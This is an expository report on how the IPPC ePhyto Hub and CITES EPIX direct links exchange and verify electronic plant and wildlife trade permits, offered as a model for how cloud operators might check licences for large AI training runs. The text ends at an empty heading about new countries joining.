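# Electronic permit exchange in wildlife and plant trade as a model for checking AI training licences

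## What a permit check has to establish

International trade in plants and wildlife depends on permits that one government issues and another accepts. A port officer receives a paper certificate from a foreign ministry, with a stamp, a signature and a description of the cargo, and has to decide whether to let the cargo in. Proposals to license the training of large AI models would give cloud operators, which rent out computing power, much the same task. A developer from abroad would ask to rent machines and show a licence from its own government, and the operator would have to decide whether to accept it. Over the past decade or so, governments have begun to replace stamped paper permits for plants and wildlife with data they send one another, so these systems could be a model for checking AI licences across borders.

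An AI training licence would be an official permission to carry out one specified large training run. A training run is the long computation in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit data. The largest runs use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A licence would presumably name the developer, the size of the run, where and when it may take place, and any conditions. As of December 2026, no international AI training licence exists and no treaty provides for one, so proposals for how a cloud operator should check one cannot yet be tested against practice.

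The officer and the operator need to establish the same four things: that the authority named on the permit issued it, that nobody has altered it since, that it is still valid, and that it describes what is in front of them, whether that is a crate of orchids or a job on several thousand chips. A smuggler can present a genuine, unaltered, unexpired permit for captive-bred parrots with a crate of wild-caught ones, and only the fourth check can reveal the fraud. Checking a permit also does not show whether the authority should have issued it. If an official took a bribe to issue the permit, it is still genuine, and an officer abroad who looks only at the document will accept it.

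### The two treaties and their permits

The *International Plant Protection Convention* (1997), or IPPC, is a treaty against the spread of plant pests between countries. Each of its more than 180 parties runs a national plant protection organization (NPPO), which inspects plants for export and issues phytosanitary certificates. A phytosanitary certificate is the exporting state's official statement, sent to the importing country's NPPO, that a consignment of plants meets the importing state's plant health rules. Only a qualified public officer with the NPPO's authority may issue one, so that importing authorities can accept certificates "with confidence as dependable documents" (Article V). Importing states may still turn away, treat or destroy consignments that break their rules.

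The officer certifies that the plants "are considered to be free" from the pests that the importing state has named. Under the IPPC's standard *Phytosanitary certificates* (2022), this means free of pests in numbers that inspection can detect, so some pests will get through even when the certificate is honest.

The *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (CITES) aims to keep international trade from endangering the survival of wild species. Its parties sort species into three appendices. Appendix I is for species threatened with extinction, which the parties allow to be traded only in exceptional circumstances. Appendix II is mainly for species that could become threatened if trade went unregulated, and Appendix III is for species that one country protects at home and wants other countries' help with.

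A Management Authority in each country grants the permits. Before it grants an export permit for a species in Appendix I or II, a Scientific Authority must advise that the export will not harm the species' survival, and the Management Authority must be satisfied that the specimen was obtained legally. Appendix I species also need an import permit from the importing state. The trader presents the papers at the border, and the importing state's Management Authority cancels and keeps the export permit.

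An importing country has less of its own at stake in carefully checking a CITES permit than in checking a phytosanitary certificate. A false phytosanitary certificate can let a pest into the importing country, whereas a false CITES permit mostly harms wild populations elsewhere.

### How officers check paper

The proof of who issued a paper permit is physical. A CITES permit carries the Management Authority's name, a control number and any identifying stamp, and one authority can ask another for impressions of its stamps to compare. *Permits and certificates (Rev. CoP20)*, a resolution the CITES parties last amended in late 2025, also recommends that each government send the CITES Secretariat the names of the officials who may sign permits, with three specimens of each signature, and report any change within a month.

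About 80 parties add a numbered security stamp, which the issuing official cancels with a signature and a seal. That figure comes from the CITES Secretariat's *Authentication and control of permits* (2022), which summarises a study of seventeen parties. Eight of them used security stamps, while others relied on features such as watermarks and special paper. Four printed two-dimensional barcodes on their permits.

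The Secretariat wrote that such a barcode cannot be forged, which is too strong. Anyone with a printer can make a QR code. The protection comes from what the code contains or links to, such as a record on the issuing authority's website, but a forger can also build a website. Under the Department of Agriculture's *Australia's importing country requirements for phytosanitary certificates* (2023), Australian officers refuse paper certificates from May 2023 onwards that carry a QR code but no signature, date and stamp.

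Officers look for alterations by eye. Under the IPPC, any change or erasure that the issuing authority has not certified invalidates the certificate. CITES parties agree to refuse permits with crossings-out unless the issuing authority has stamped and signed the correction. Under the IPPC standard, officials should also draw a line through empty sections of the form, or write "None", so that nobody can fill them in later.

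Validity is harder to check, because a paper document does not show later changes to its legal status. An officer can read the expiry date, and a CITES export permit lasts six months at most, but the officer cannot tell from the paper whether the issuing authority has since cancelled it. Under the IPPC standard, an authority that cancels a certificate should get it back or, if it cannot, print on the replacement that it cancels the earlier number. This does not help an officer who sees only the old certificate. CITES authorities are supposed to warn the destination country immediately when a permit is lost, stolen or void, which works if the warning reaches the responsible officer before the goods arrive.

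A permit check also has to establish that the permit has not already been used. Each CITES consignment needs its own permit, so the importing authority takes the used one out of circulation. A photocopy that passed as an original would defeat this rule, which is one reason authorities insist on originals. Australia's Department of Agriculture (2020) told its exporters to keep sending original certificates by courier ahead of the goods. The British ministry Defra requires the original to travel with the goods even though the importer also uploads a PDF of it. When the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted air freight and courier mail, some foreign NPPOs told the Department of Agriculture (2020) that they could not supply originals. The United States accepted uploaded copies for a time, but from October 2022 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) took only paper originals or certificates sent electronically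 by the other government.

Finally, a check has to establish that the goods match the permit. Phytosanitary certificates carry lot numbers, container numbers, botanical names and quantities for this purpose. CITES adds a procedure that officials call wet-stamping. *Physical endorsement of permits and certificates* (2018), a paper by Australia and Switzerland for the treaty's Standing Committee, describes how it works. The exporter brings the shipment and the permit to a customs office. The officer checks the contents, writes the quantity and the number of the transport document on the permit, then signs and stamps it. The stamp is meant to show that the exporter presented the permit before shipping and that the contents match it, and to prevent a second shipment on the same permit.

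Australia and Switzerland argued that officers at busy ports cannot open every shipment and count the contents. The United States alone imported more than 42 million CITES specimens in 2015. A stamp without an inspection misleads the importing country into thinking that somebody checked the shipment. The two governments had an interest in making this argument, because they wanted exporters to be able to endorse their own permits, but the CITES Secretariat's later study supports their factual claims. Only five of the seventeen parties required an inspection of every export, and the Secretariat accepted that an endorsement does not always mean that anyone verified the contents.

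An officer who still has doubts can ask the issuing authority. For phytosanitary certificates from Australia, an email from the foreign NPPO is enough. Most of the seventeen CITES parties would hold a shipment if its permit lacked the export endorsement and write to the Management Authority that issued it. The CITES resolution asks that authority to try to answer within 15 days, and within 30 at most. That is a very long time to hold a crate of live reptiles, so officers can query only the few permits that look suspicious. The answer may also be forged, so the parties advise one another to check that the details on a confirming email or fax match the official CITES directory.

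### What changes when the permit is data

Structured data is information in labelled fields that software can read directly. An ePhyto, the electronic form of a phytosanitary certificate, is structured data in XML, a text format that labels each item with its name. According to the IPPC, it contains everything in the paper version. A scan or emailed PDF is not structured data, because a person still has to read it. Fields and standard codes let the importing country's software compare the quantity on the certificate with the quantity on the customs declaration, often well before the ship arrives. But the importing state must first agree to accept electronic certificates. At the start of 2023, New Zealand was the only country from which Australia cleared imports on electronic certificates; the Department of Agriculture (2025) later extended this to certain products from the United States and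 South Korea.

A digital signature replaces the stamp and handwritten signature on a paper permit. The issuing authority keeps one number secret, its private key, and publishes a matching number, the public key. To sign a permit, the authority's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The checker's software computes the fingerprint again from the file it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits. If anyone has changed even one digit, the test fails. With this one test, the checker can therefore answer two of the four questions: who issued the permit and whether anyone altered it.

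A digital signature shows that an authority issued a permit only if the authority has kept its private key secret and the checker has the right public key. Paper permits raise a similar problem, since the checker needs the right specimen signature for comparison. A digital signature also doesn't show whether a permit has been cancelled, because it still passes the test after cancellation.

Some electronic permits lack a signature of this kind. A document submitted to the 2022 CITES conference suggested that authenticated identification of the responsible official, in a system with adequate safeguards, could be equivalent to a signature and seal. The proof may then be held in the issuing authority's records. In that case, a checker abroad cannot verify the permit from the file alone and has to trust or consult the system it came from.

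Computers also have to identify one another before they exchange anything, and they do this with network certificates, which are unrelated to plant health certificates. A network certificate is a small signed file in which an organisation that both sides trust confirms that a public key belongs to a particular computer, such as a ministry's server. When two machines connect, one or both present a certificate, and they then set up an encrypted channel. Every network certificate has an expiry date. If the owner forgets to renew it, a properly configured machine at the other end refuses the connection, even if the permits are genuine.

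The channel protects a permit only in transit. The IPPC standard advises NPPOs to encrypt certificates during transmission, but makes encryption that lasts after delivery optional. If a permit has no signature of its own, trusting it means trusting the computer systems that send and receive it.

### Relay, direct link and status service

Authorities can connect their systems in several ways. A relay, such as the IPPC's central server, the ePhyto Hub, delivers each message to a named recipient and keeps no lasting copy. A direct link joins the systems of two authorities, and CITES states have mostly exchanged permit data this way. The guide *Phytosanitary certificate (ePhyto)* lists both methods for plant health, along with a regional platform for the Pacific Alliance countries of Latin America.

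A relay saves more connections as more states join. Linking 180 states directly in pairs would take 180 × 179 / 2 = 16,110 links, while connecting each state to one relay would take 180. The real saving is smaller because few states trade with all the others. A relay failure would also affect every state that depends on it, whereas the failure of a direct link would affect only two.

Relays and direct links can both deliver a permit as it stood when it was sent. If the issuing authority cancels the permit the next day, it has to send a second message, which the checker may not connect to the first. A status service instead lets the checker query the issuing authority's current records at any time to see whether a permit is still valid. The CITES resolution recommends similar electronic systems, in which any party's authorities can find out whether a permit is valid or already used. But when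 the CITES Secretariat reported in 2022, none of the seventeen parties could electronically track what happened to a permit across a border.

A status service has two drawbacks that a relay does not: the issuing authority can see who is asking about which permit, and when, and the service has to be running whenever a checker needs it. During an outage, a checker who holds a signed copy can at least test the signature, but one who depends on a live answer needs a rule for how to proceed without it.

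## How a plant health certificate travels through the ePhyto Hub

### Why governments built a hub

By 2012 several NPPOs were developing their own systems for electronic certificates and connecting them in pairs. At a meeting in Paris that year, experts warned that this could produce many incompatible formats and cancel part of the benefit, according to IPPC's *The global ePhyto solution* (2016). Two agencies that wanted a direct link had to agree on a technical description of how their servers would exchange messages, and each might have to agree on a different one with its next partner.

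If *n* states all exchange certificates directly, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, because each state has *n* − 1 partners and each link serves two states. In March 2026 the IPPC counted 100 states exchanging live through the Hub. Connecting them directly would take 4,950 links. The IPPC's *ePhyto Feasibility Study* (2016) put the cost of negotiating and building one link at about USD 50,000 and the cost of building a hub at about USD 350,000. At those prices, a hub is cheaper to build than direct links once five states all exchange with one another, because they would need ten links and a hub costs as much as seven.

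The comparison somewhat overstates the hub's advantage. Every state needs software to produce and receive certificates, whichever way it connects. The full project also included this software for states that had none, as well as trials in three developing countries. It cost about USD 1.7 million, according to the *ePhyto Solution Evaluation Report* from the Standards and Trade Development Facility (STDF), the project's main funder. At USD 50,000 a link, nine states would have spent slightly more than that on connecting to one another directly, so the case for a hub still holds at the higher figure.

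A hub saves work only if all states fill in the message in the same way. The rules they agreed on are in Appendix 1 to ISPM 12, the IPPC's standard on phytosanitary certificates. The Commission on Phytosanitary Measures, the treaty's governing body, adopted a revised ISPM 12 in 2011, before the electronic appendix was finished, and adopted the appendix in April 2014. According to the IPPC's *Factsheet 4* (2016), the appendix covers the structure of the XML message, the names of countries, plants and pests, and the wording for consignments, treatments and additional declarations. The IPPC's *Mapping ISPM 12 to ePhyto standard Export certificate* (2017) gives programmers the XML label for each item on the paper form.

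Additional declarations do not yet have a common format. These are extra statements that an importing state demands, for instance that the plants come from an area free of a certain pest. Importing states publish these demands in different places and in their own words. IPPC (2026) reports that missing or incorrect declarations often delay shipments and force authorities to reissue certificates, and it proposed to start designing a common format. There is also no structured way yet to certify a consignment of mixed goods, so authorities attach extra documents in their own formats.

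The ePhyto Steering Group, which consists of plant health officials from different world regions, compared designs for the Hub in 2015 and early 2016. It wanted a simple first version that placed no obligations on states beyond those they already had with paper certificates. It chose a web service for sending certificates, in which one computer calls functions on another over an encrypted connection. The group also considered secure email but thought supporting both would be too expensive. It let each state choose whether the Hub pushes certificates to the state's server or the state logs on and pulls them. Pulling is easier to set up, but the group's technical advisers thought pushing works better in some settings, such as land borders.

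The group also had to decide how computers would prove which state they belonged to. It preferred network certificates to passwords because it knew of no standard way to distribute and store passwords securely. It considered a separate authentication service for all states, but dropped the idea because states would have found it controversial to hand this task to another authority. It also rejected signed receipts, which would have stopped an importing agency from falsely denying that it had received a plant health certificate, because agencies had no duty to sign for paper certificates.

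The UN International Computing Centre (UNICC), which provides computing services to UN bodies, built and runs the Hub. The 2016 plan called for the Hub to go live in January 2017. UNICC finished the software in September 2017, and nine countries connected their national systems in October, as UNICC's *IPPC ePhyto Certificates Global Hub Rollout* (2018) describes. Some began exchanging certificates for real consignments in January 2018, and the countries had made about 10,000 exchanges by early March.

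The pilot ended on 31 March 2018 with ten NPPOs taking part. IPPC (2018) concluded that it had shown exchange through a single point was feasible. The pilot also revealed technical problems, including countries' need for a tool to help put their data into the common format. UNICC and the steering group delayed adding more countries while they dealt with these problems. In a separate trial, Ghana, Samoa and Sri Lanka tested the Generic ePhyto National System (GeNS), a web application that lets a state without its own software issue, send and receive ePhytos. The project as a whole ended in 2020.

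### One certificate from Samoa to Sweden

Suppose a Samoan exporter wants to ship taro to Sweden. Samoa sends its certificates through the Hub to TRACES, the European Commission's online system for certificates on plants, animals and food. The European Commission's *List of third countries and overseas territories* (2025) includes Samoa among the countries whose electronic certificates replace paper at EU borders, as does a newer Polish version, gov.pl's *Kraje trzecie i terytoria zamorskie wydające elektroniczne świadectwa fitosanitarne*.

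The steps below mostly follow IPPC's *HUB Web Service API* (2018), a manual for programmers who connect national systems to the Hub. UNICC has changed the software many times since this version of the manual came out in March 2018, but UNICC's *IPPC ePhyto Solution, Four Years In* (2022) says that no release has broken existing operations, so the basic sequence should still hold. A larger change may come from an upgrade of the interface technology, which the IPPC listed among its plans in January 2026. The upgrade would cost USD 60,000 to 70,000 and make it easier to connect the Hub with customs systems.

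A Samoan inspector examines the taro and then completes the certificate in GeNS. Under the 2016 design, inspectors can complete and cancel certificates, while users with fewer rights can only enter data. Once an officer has authorised the certificate, GeNS converts it to XML and sends it automatically. According to IPPC's *The Global ePhyto Hub* (2019), a state with its own software must produce the XML itself, build the message as the mapping document prescribes, and be able to send and receive messages.

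GeNS places the XML in what the manual calls an envelope. As with a letter, the outside carries the information needed for delivery. The envelope's header for the Samoan certificate would contain these fields:

| Header field | Value in this example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| From | WS | Country code of the exporting state, Samoa |
| To | SE | Country code of the importing state, Sweden |
| CertificateType | 851 | Phytosanitary certificate (657 is one for re-export) |
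| CertificateStatus | 70 | Issued (39 is approved, 40 withdrawn, 41 rejected) |
| NPPOCertificateNumber | Samoa's own number | Links the message to Samoa's records |
| HUBTrackingNumber | Added by the Hub | Identifies this envelope |
| HUBTrackingInfo | PendingDelivery | Shows how far delivery has got |

The sending system presents its network certificate when it connects, and the Hub accepts an envelope only if the country in the From field matches that certificate. If a computer registered to Fiji tried to send a plant health certificate from Samoa, the Hub would refuse it. The Hub also checks whether the destination country has joined and whether the type and status codes are on its list. If a check fails, the Hub returns the message "FailedDelivery" with the reason.

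This match is the main way the Hub helps establish who issued a permit, and its value depends on how the country registered. UNICC creates an account for an NPPO only after the country's official IPPC contact point has confirmed the request. Someone who deceived the contact point or stole the network certificate's private key could send certificates in the country's name. The match also identifies only a computer system. Whether the person who pressed the button in Samoa was an authorised officer depends on how well GeNS and the Samoan administrators control user accounts.

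If the envelope passes, the Hub stores it and replies with a tracking number, which Samoa's system can use to check on delivery. The receiving system does not have to be online at that moment. A system that pulls its certificates from the Hub can connect later and receive up to 50 envelopes at a time, or as few as one if the connection is slow. For systems that have certificates pushed to them, IPPC's *Service Requirements Specifications* (2017) set a default of one delivery round every two hours during office hours in the receiving country's capital.

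Sweden's certificates arrive in TRACES. UNICC later added channels, which let one system handle messages for several countries, and by 2022 TRACES did this for 26 EU members. Once the receiving system saves the certificate, it sends the tracking number back to the Hub as an acknowledgement. The Hub then deletes the envelope and changes its delivery status to "Delivered".

An acknowledgement only confirms that the message has arrived. According to the manual, importing systems should send it whether or not the certificate is acceptable, because they assess the certificate separately. Since March 2018 they have also been able to return a comment on faulty formatting, which changes the delivery status to "DeliveredWithWarnings". The manual's sample comment is a request that the exporting country leave milliseconds out of its dates.

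According to the Swedish Board of Agriculture's *List of countries that can issue valid electronic phytosanitary certificates in TRACES*, a valid certificate has a star in front of its reference number and shows a green padlock when the Swedish officer opens it on screen. These symbols show that the certificate carries a valid digital signature, and both must be there before the electronic version can replace paper.

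### What the Hub does not check or keep

The Hub reads only the header. Under the 2017 specification, the importing country's software must open the certificate and check whether it follows the standard. The designers chose this arrangement because states regard their trade data as confidential and because a relay that ignores the content is simpler to build. When a consignment crosses a third country, the exporting NPPO has to send that country a separate envelope, partly so that the Hub never needs to read the certificate to find the route.

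Since July 2018, countries have also had a validation tool that tests a message's format and reports errors that would keep the receiving system from reading it. In 2025 UNICC extended the validation to warn about packaging codes not on the common list. According to UNICC, receiving systems confirmed 92% of messages as readable in the year before March 2022. The remaining 8% presumably includes faulty messages and messages that nobody collected. These checks cover only a message's form, so a certificate for taro that no inspector has seen passes the validation as long as the codes are right.

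The Hub also keeps no register of valid certificates, only a log of transactions. Each entry records the sender, the recipient, the certificate's number, type and status, the delivery status and the time. Under the 2017 specification, entries stay online for a year and in an archive for seven. An NPPO can see the entries for certificates it sent or received, and UNICC's administrators can see all of them. Importers, banks and other outsiders have no access. The log shows only what happened to each message, so if Samoa withdraws a certificate a week after delivery, the entry for the first envelope still reads "Delivered".

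After the Hub delivers an envelope and deletes it, a copy can remain in backups for up to a month if the envelope was in the queue when a backup ran. Under the specification, UNICC keeps encrypted daily backups for a week and weekly backups for four weeks. These backups are for restoring the system after a failure. A state that wants to prove years later what a certificate contained has to rely on its own records or its trading partner's.

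### Withdrawn and uncollected certificates

If the Samoan authorities find out a day later that the taro came from an infested field, the inspector cancels the certificate, and Samoa's system sends Sweden a new envelope with status 40 ("withdrawn") in the header. The Hub handles it like any other message, assigning it a new tracking number and holding it until TRACES collects it. The manual describes no function for recalling or changing a submitted envelope. If the consignment crosses other countries that received the certificate, Samoa has to send the withdrawal to each of them too.

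According to the IPPC specification, the certificate's actual status is in the XML inside the envelope, and the Hub uses the status in the header, here 40, only for its own reporting. The receiving system has to open the second message, find the earlier certificate with the same number and mark it as withdrawn. If its software does not do this, the officer may see two contradictory documents, or only the first.

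Even when the software works, a withdrawal may arrive too late. An importing system on the default push schedule could receive it two hours after it was sent, or the next morning if Samoa sends it in the evening, capital time. The delay hardly matters for taro on a ship, but cut flowers that arrive by air could have left the airport by then. Withdrawals still travel faster than they do on paper, but the officer cannot use the Hub to check whether a certificate is valid at the moment of deciding.

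An importing state that finds a problem with a consignment is supposed to notify the exporting state. The Hub has a message type for replies, but it lacks some of the data that such a notice needs. In January 2026, the IPPC was still analysing how to extend the message type and had not estimated the cost.

A certificate can also get stuck because the importing country's system never collects it. By default, the Hub waits five days, then deletes the envelope, records the delivery as failed and emails both NPPOs. The exporting NPPO can set a different period. If it misses the email and does not check the delivery status, its officers may believe the certificate has arrived while the consignment waits at a foreign port without one. At the IPPC's *ePhyto Steering Group Meeting* (2026) in February, members discussed alerts for certificates that the destination country has not collected after one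 day.

The Hub returns "EnvelopeNotExists" when it has no record of a tracking number. The number may be wrong, or a serious technical failure may have destroyed the envelope. The exporting system then has to send the certificate again, so each NPPO needs its own copy of every certificate it issues. A later section describes the Hub's failure in January 2026, which showed how much depends on such arrangements.

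### Signatures, encryption and printed copies

The Hub does not require a digital signature on the certificate itself. The steering group considered one in 2016 but decided it was unnecessary for the time being because secure transmission already protected the certificate. It conceded that a signature could be critical for fully paperless trade. A signed certificate could still be verified if an NPPO passed it on to a company or, when goods are re-exported, to a third country.

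The group decided against encrypting the content of messages while they waited in the Hub, although the Commission on Phytosanitary Measures had wanted this. The group argued that the connections to and from the Hub were already encrypted, that an agreement with the operator would protect the content in between, and that encrypting stored messages was technically difficult. Two states can still encrypt the certificates they exchange if the recipient can decrypt them.

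This reasoning holds against someone who taps the line between an NPPO and the Hub, but it is weaker against someone who breaks into the Hub or works there. That person could read an unencrypted certificate in the queue, or change an unsigned one without the recipient noticing. The specification's safeguards against this are organisational: only a small operations team may view the data, and each access triggers an alert to a manager outside that team. Importing states that accept unsigned certificates rely on UNICC to enforce these rules.

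Many states still print certificates, including those they issue electronically. The design for GeNS therefore included a function that lets someone outside the system compare a printed certificate with the electronic original. A QR code on the printout can make this quick by linking to the electronic record. The person who scans it can then see whether someone has changed the quantity or plant name on the paper. If the record also shows cancellations, they can check whether the certificate has been cancelled.

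The record behind the code is in the issuing country's system or in GeNS, since the Hub has deleted its copy. The website showing the record could be forged, and even if the paper matches a genuine record, another shipment may already have used the same certificate.

### The link to the EU's TRACES system

The EU goes further than the Hub's designers by requiring signatures. Under its rules, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, the EU accepts an electronic phytosanitary certificate only if it is in XML and follows the UN standard on which the ePhyto is based. The authorised officer must sign it electronically, and it must carry an electronic seal, which is an organisation's equivalent of a signature. The signature and seal must comply with the EU's general law on electronic signatures. The Samoan certificate in the example therefore needs a signature and seal that it would not need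 for a country without such a rule, and UNICC has built electronic seals into GeNS for this purpose.

Officers of a foreign authority can log in to TRACES and issue a certificate there, as those of Egypt and Tunisia do, or the authority can send one through the Hub from its own system or GeNS. In April 2025, the European Commission listed twelve countries, among them India, Indonesia and Malaysia, that sent their data through the Hub but still had to supply paper. The most likely reason is difficulty signing the XML, which the Commission official Klein named in slides on the system as one of the main obstacles to paperless trade with the EU.

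Some GeNS users also find signing hard. In February 2026 the steering group heard that setting up digital signatures was "incredibly challenging" in some countries because of the requirements and checks of the certification authorities, the organisations that confirm who owns a signing key. Signing is simpler for officers who issue certificates directly in TRACES, and the GeNS and TRACES teams agreed to meet to see whether GeNS could learn from TRACES.

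The rule has a drawback for the EU too, since the OECD found that it limits the number of countries from which EU members can receive electronic certificates, whereas the United States, which took a different approach to the IPPC's system, can exchange them with more than 100. The EU gets better proof of each certificate's origin but has to keep using paper certificates with more of its trading partners.

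Ukraine met the requirement in February 2025, when it began adding a qualified electronic signature to its certificates, but it continued to send signed paper certificates with the goods. Border inspectors then had two originals for one consignment and were unsure which one counted. In *Clarification on phytosanitary certification requirements for consignments from Ukraine*, Van Goethem (2025) wrote on behalf of the Commission that each consignment should have a single original. He strongly recommended that Ukraine stop issuing paper certificates, because the electronic signature had the same legal value as a handwritten one.

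TRACES also sends certificates for EU exports through the Hub. By the time of Klein's slides, EU members had sent more than 2,500 to the United States, Chile, Costa Rica and Argentina since 2021. Each member state had to buy its own service for electronic seals and test the connection.

Some countries can receive these certificates but cannot process them. *State of play electronic export phytosanitary certification* (2025), an overview by the Belgian food safety agency FAVV-AFSCA, reports that Brazil confirmed it could receive all certificates through the Hub. But Brazil had not finished the software for handling the data on import, so it agreed to accept a signed PDF or paper certificate in the meantime. British officials can instead log in to TRACES to confirm that an EU certificate is authentic.

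## How CITES states exchange permits without a central hub

CITES parties have been trying to exchange permits electronically since 2008, several years before the IPPC planned its Hub. They worked on a query website, then on a prototype of a central hub, and finally chose direct links between pairs of authorities. All of these efforts were called EPIX, for Electronic Permit Information eXchange.

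Unlike the ePhyto Hub, the direct design lets the importing authority fetch the permit from the issuing authority's own records while the goods are at the border, and lets the issuing authority then mark the permit as used. But *Electronic systems and information technology*, a CITES Secretariat report from February 2025, still noted the "absence of fully functioning EPIX".

### The Swiss–UK trial and the first EPIX

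In July 2008 the CITES Secretariat suggested that the Swiss and British Management Authorities try exchanging permits electronically. The two countries suited a trial. They traded a fair amount with each other, mostly in luxury leather goods such as watch straps. Switzerland already had an electronic permit system that Britain could learn from, and the agency hosting the British authority had money and technical staff.

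The heads of the two authorities described their plans in CITES World's *CITES and the advent of electronic permitting* (2009). They wanted to exchange permits as data and have border officers report electronically what had actually crossed. They also hoped to produce standards that other pairs of countries could copy. The trial was still "proposed", so the article lists expected benefits but no results.

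The first EPIX was meant to be a website where authorities could look up permits much sooner than annual CITES trade reports allowed. Parties submit those reports by 31 October of the following year, so a shipment from January could take up to 22 months to appear. Until then, an authority that wanted to verify a foreign permit had to ask the issuing authority directly. The UN Environment Programme's World Conservation Monitoring Centre (UNEP-WCMC) in Cambridge, which keeps the CITES trade database, set out to build the site, and the European Commission and the United Kingdom paid for it.

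An officer would log in and enter the permit number or any other known details. If the central database did not contain the permit, the site would email the issuing authority, whose staff could confirm the details by clicking a link or add missing ones on a form. The site would send reminders if nobody replied. It would also store the answer for the next officer with the same question.

UNEP-WCMC's *Progress Report On EPIX (Electronic Permit Information eXchange)* (2010) describes three ways for countries to supply their data. Those with suitable software could connect it to the central database, and others could upload batches of permits from a spreadsheet. An authority with only email and a web browser could answer queries one at a time. By November 2010, UNEP-WCMC could retrieve a full year of permit data from the Czech Republic and had built the batch upload. It expected to finish the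 email option in early 2011.

This made joining easy, but the answers could be out of date. If an authority uploaded its permits once a month and cancelled one the day after an upload, the site would keep showing that permit as valid until the next upload, weeks later. Emailed answers could also be out of date, because the site kept them for later enquirers. Only countries that let the site fetch each permit on demand would have offered something close to a status service.

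### From a clearing-house to direct links

In 2013 the parties asked a working group to develop EPIX with UNEP-WCMC into a clearing-house for electronic permits. The clearing-house would pass permits between national systems and serve as a central registry for checking them. In the same decision, the parties called for a ready-to-use permit system for developing regions.

Switzerland supported the work on EPIX, but the wider programme had trouble finding money. The working group's chair approached donors, including companies, on behalf of developing countries that wanted electronic permit systems. These approaches had produced no funding by April 2016, according to CITES's *Electronic systems and information technologies* (2016), while the IPPC had recently received its grant for ePhyto.

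France and Switzerland had meanwhile begun to link their own permit systems. They planned to test the link in late 2016 and put it into operation by the end of the year. In 2017 they completed a feasibility study of a central hub with UNEP-WCMC, which built a first prototype. CITES's *Electronic systems and information technologies* (2019) reports that they concluded a secure hub would need much preparation, agreements between the parties and substantial funds to build and maintain. They continued with the direct link instead.

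The query website was supposed to grow into the clearing-house, so it probably lost its purpose when its main supporter turned to direct links. It is unclear when the website went out of use. By 2018, the name EPIX had a new meaning. CITES (2018) defined it as a set of specifications for exchanging permits and stated that it "is not a software solution or a system".

That 2018 paper, which Switzerland submitted as chair of the working group, also argues against a hub. A hub is a single point of failure, and somebody has to fund it, supervise it and audit its operator. Some countries require government data to stay on servers under their own jurisdiction, so the parties could negotiate for years and still end up with a hub that some of them could not use. A hub also has to decrypt each message briefly, which exposes the message to intruders.

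Although the ePhyto Hub has most of these weaknesses, 100 states use it. The paper claims that making a hub equally secure and reliable would cost considerably more, but it gives no figures. Switzerland, which submitted the paper, was already building a direct link at the time. The paper's technical advice is also not always careful, since it recommends version 3.0 or later of TLS, the standard for encrypted internet connections, whose newest version is 1.3.

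The working group left open the option of a hub, writing in CITES's *Electronic systems and information technologies* (2021) that alternatives to direct links deserved close attention.

### A direct exchange step by step

The *Guidelines and specifications for Electronic Permit Information eXchange (EPIX)* (2021), from CITES and the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), set out the procedure for direct exchange. They include a sample permit for alligator-leather watch straps that a Swiss company sends to Norway.

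The permit is an XML file with three parts. The first identifies the data format. The second, the header, gives the permit's number, type, validity dates and issuing authority. The third names the sender and recipient and describes the goods, which are five watch straps made from wild-caught *Alligator mississippiensis*, an Appendix II species. It also lists the earlier permits under which the leather left the United States and then France. CITES adapted this format from eCERT, a standard for agricultural certificates developed by UN/CEFACT, the UN body for trade data standards.

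The exporter applies to the Swiss Management Authority for a permit. If the authority approves, it stores the permit in its database, and this record counts as the original. The exporter receives the permit number and a token, a random four-character code such as "c6e8", and enters both in the export declaration. Swiss customs gets the permit data from the Management Authority and compares it with the declaration. After clearing the shipment, customs reports back the actual quantity, the date, the customs office and the air waybill number.

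The exporter then sends the number and token to the buyer in Norway, who enters them in the import declaration. Norwegian customs asks its own Management Authority for the permit, and that authority requests it from the Swiss one. The two authorities' systems have four messages for this dialogue:

| Message | What it does | Effect on the permit |
|---|---|---|
| GetNonFinalCitesCertificate | Requests a copy, as often as needed | None; it stays "issued" |
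| GetFinalCitesCertificate | Requests the copy for the actual import, once only | Changes it to "used" |
| ConfirmQuantities | Reports how much arrived | Updates the issuing authority's trade records |
| ServiceState | Asks whether the other system is running | None |

Importers often file a declaration before the goods arrive and correct it several times, so the first message can be repeated. Once the declaration is final, the Norwegian authority sends the final request. The Swiss system then marks the permit as used and returns the data. It answers any later final request for the same permit with "Cites already used".

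Unlike the sender of an ePhyto, the issuing authority releases a copy of the permit only when a checker asks, so the checker sees the current record. The authority also marks the permit as used, so a trader who gives the same number and token to buyers in two countries should be able to use the permit only once.

This protection against reuse depends on governments letting one another write to their permit databases. Switzerland distinguishes between partner countries that may only read its permits and those that may also change a permit's status. A country with read-only access cannot send the final request, so a permit it accepts stays "issued". Under the Swiss rules, such a country can also obtain a permit that another country has already collected.

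The 2021 guidelines also omit the "cancelled" status that the 2018 paper had proposed, and list only "issued" and "used". Under the Swiss rules, the system would presumably report a cancelled permit as "not available". The Norwegian officer would know not to accept it, but could not tell whether the Swiss authority had cancelled it or somebody had mistyped the number.

The token mainly guards against typing errors and guessed permit numbers. Its four characters, each a letter or digit, allow about 1.7 million combinations. That is few for a password, but an outsider would first have to connect as a recognised authority, since the Swiss system identifies the calling country by its network certificate.

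The guidelines do not require a digital signature on the permit. Several parties had worried that CITES would make them compulsory even though many countries' laws do not recognise signatures certified abroad. Parties accept an official's authenticated login instead, provided the software records who approved or changed each permit. Authorities should keep these records for at least five years after the permit expires.

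Because the exchange depends on live responses, it also needs rules for failures. If the connection fails for less than half a day, the importing authority pauses electronic processing. If it fails for longer, the authority may go back to paper and update the electronic records afterwards. If the importing authority loses the data after a final request, the issuing authority has to reset the permit so that it can be collected again.

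When an importing country refuses a shipment and sends it back, it informs the issuing authority, which reviews the case and cancels the permit. Under the guidelines, the importing country does not notify the issuing authority when it seizes a shipment, because the transaction is then finished as far as that authority is concerned. This rule is odd for a treaty against harmful wildlife trade, since the issuing authority may be well placed to investigate the exporter.

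In 2021, after France and Switzerland had been working on their link for about five years, some of the procedure was still unsettled. France sent quantities only after the final request, whereas Switzerland did not want to implement this step as shown in the guidelines. The authorities had not decided whether an importing country could still request an ordinary copy after the permit had been used.

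### How a new country would join

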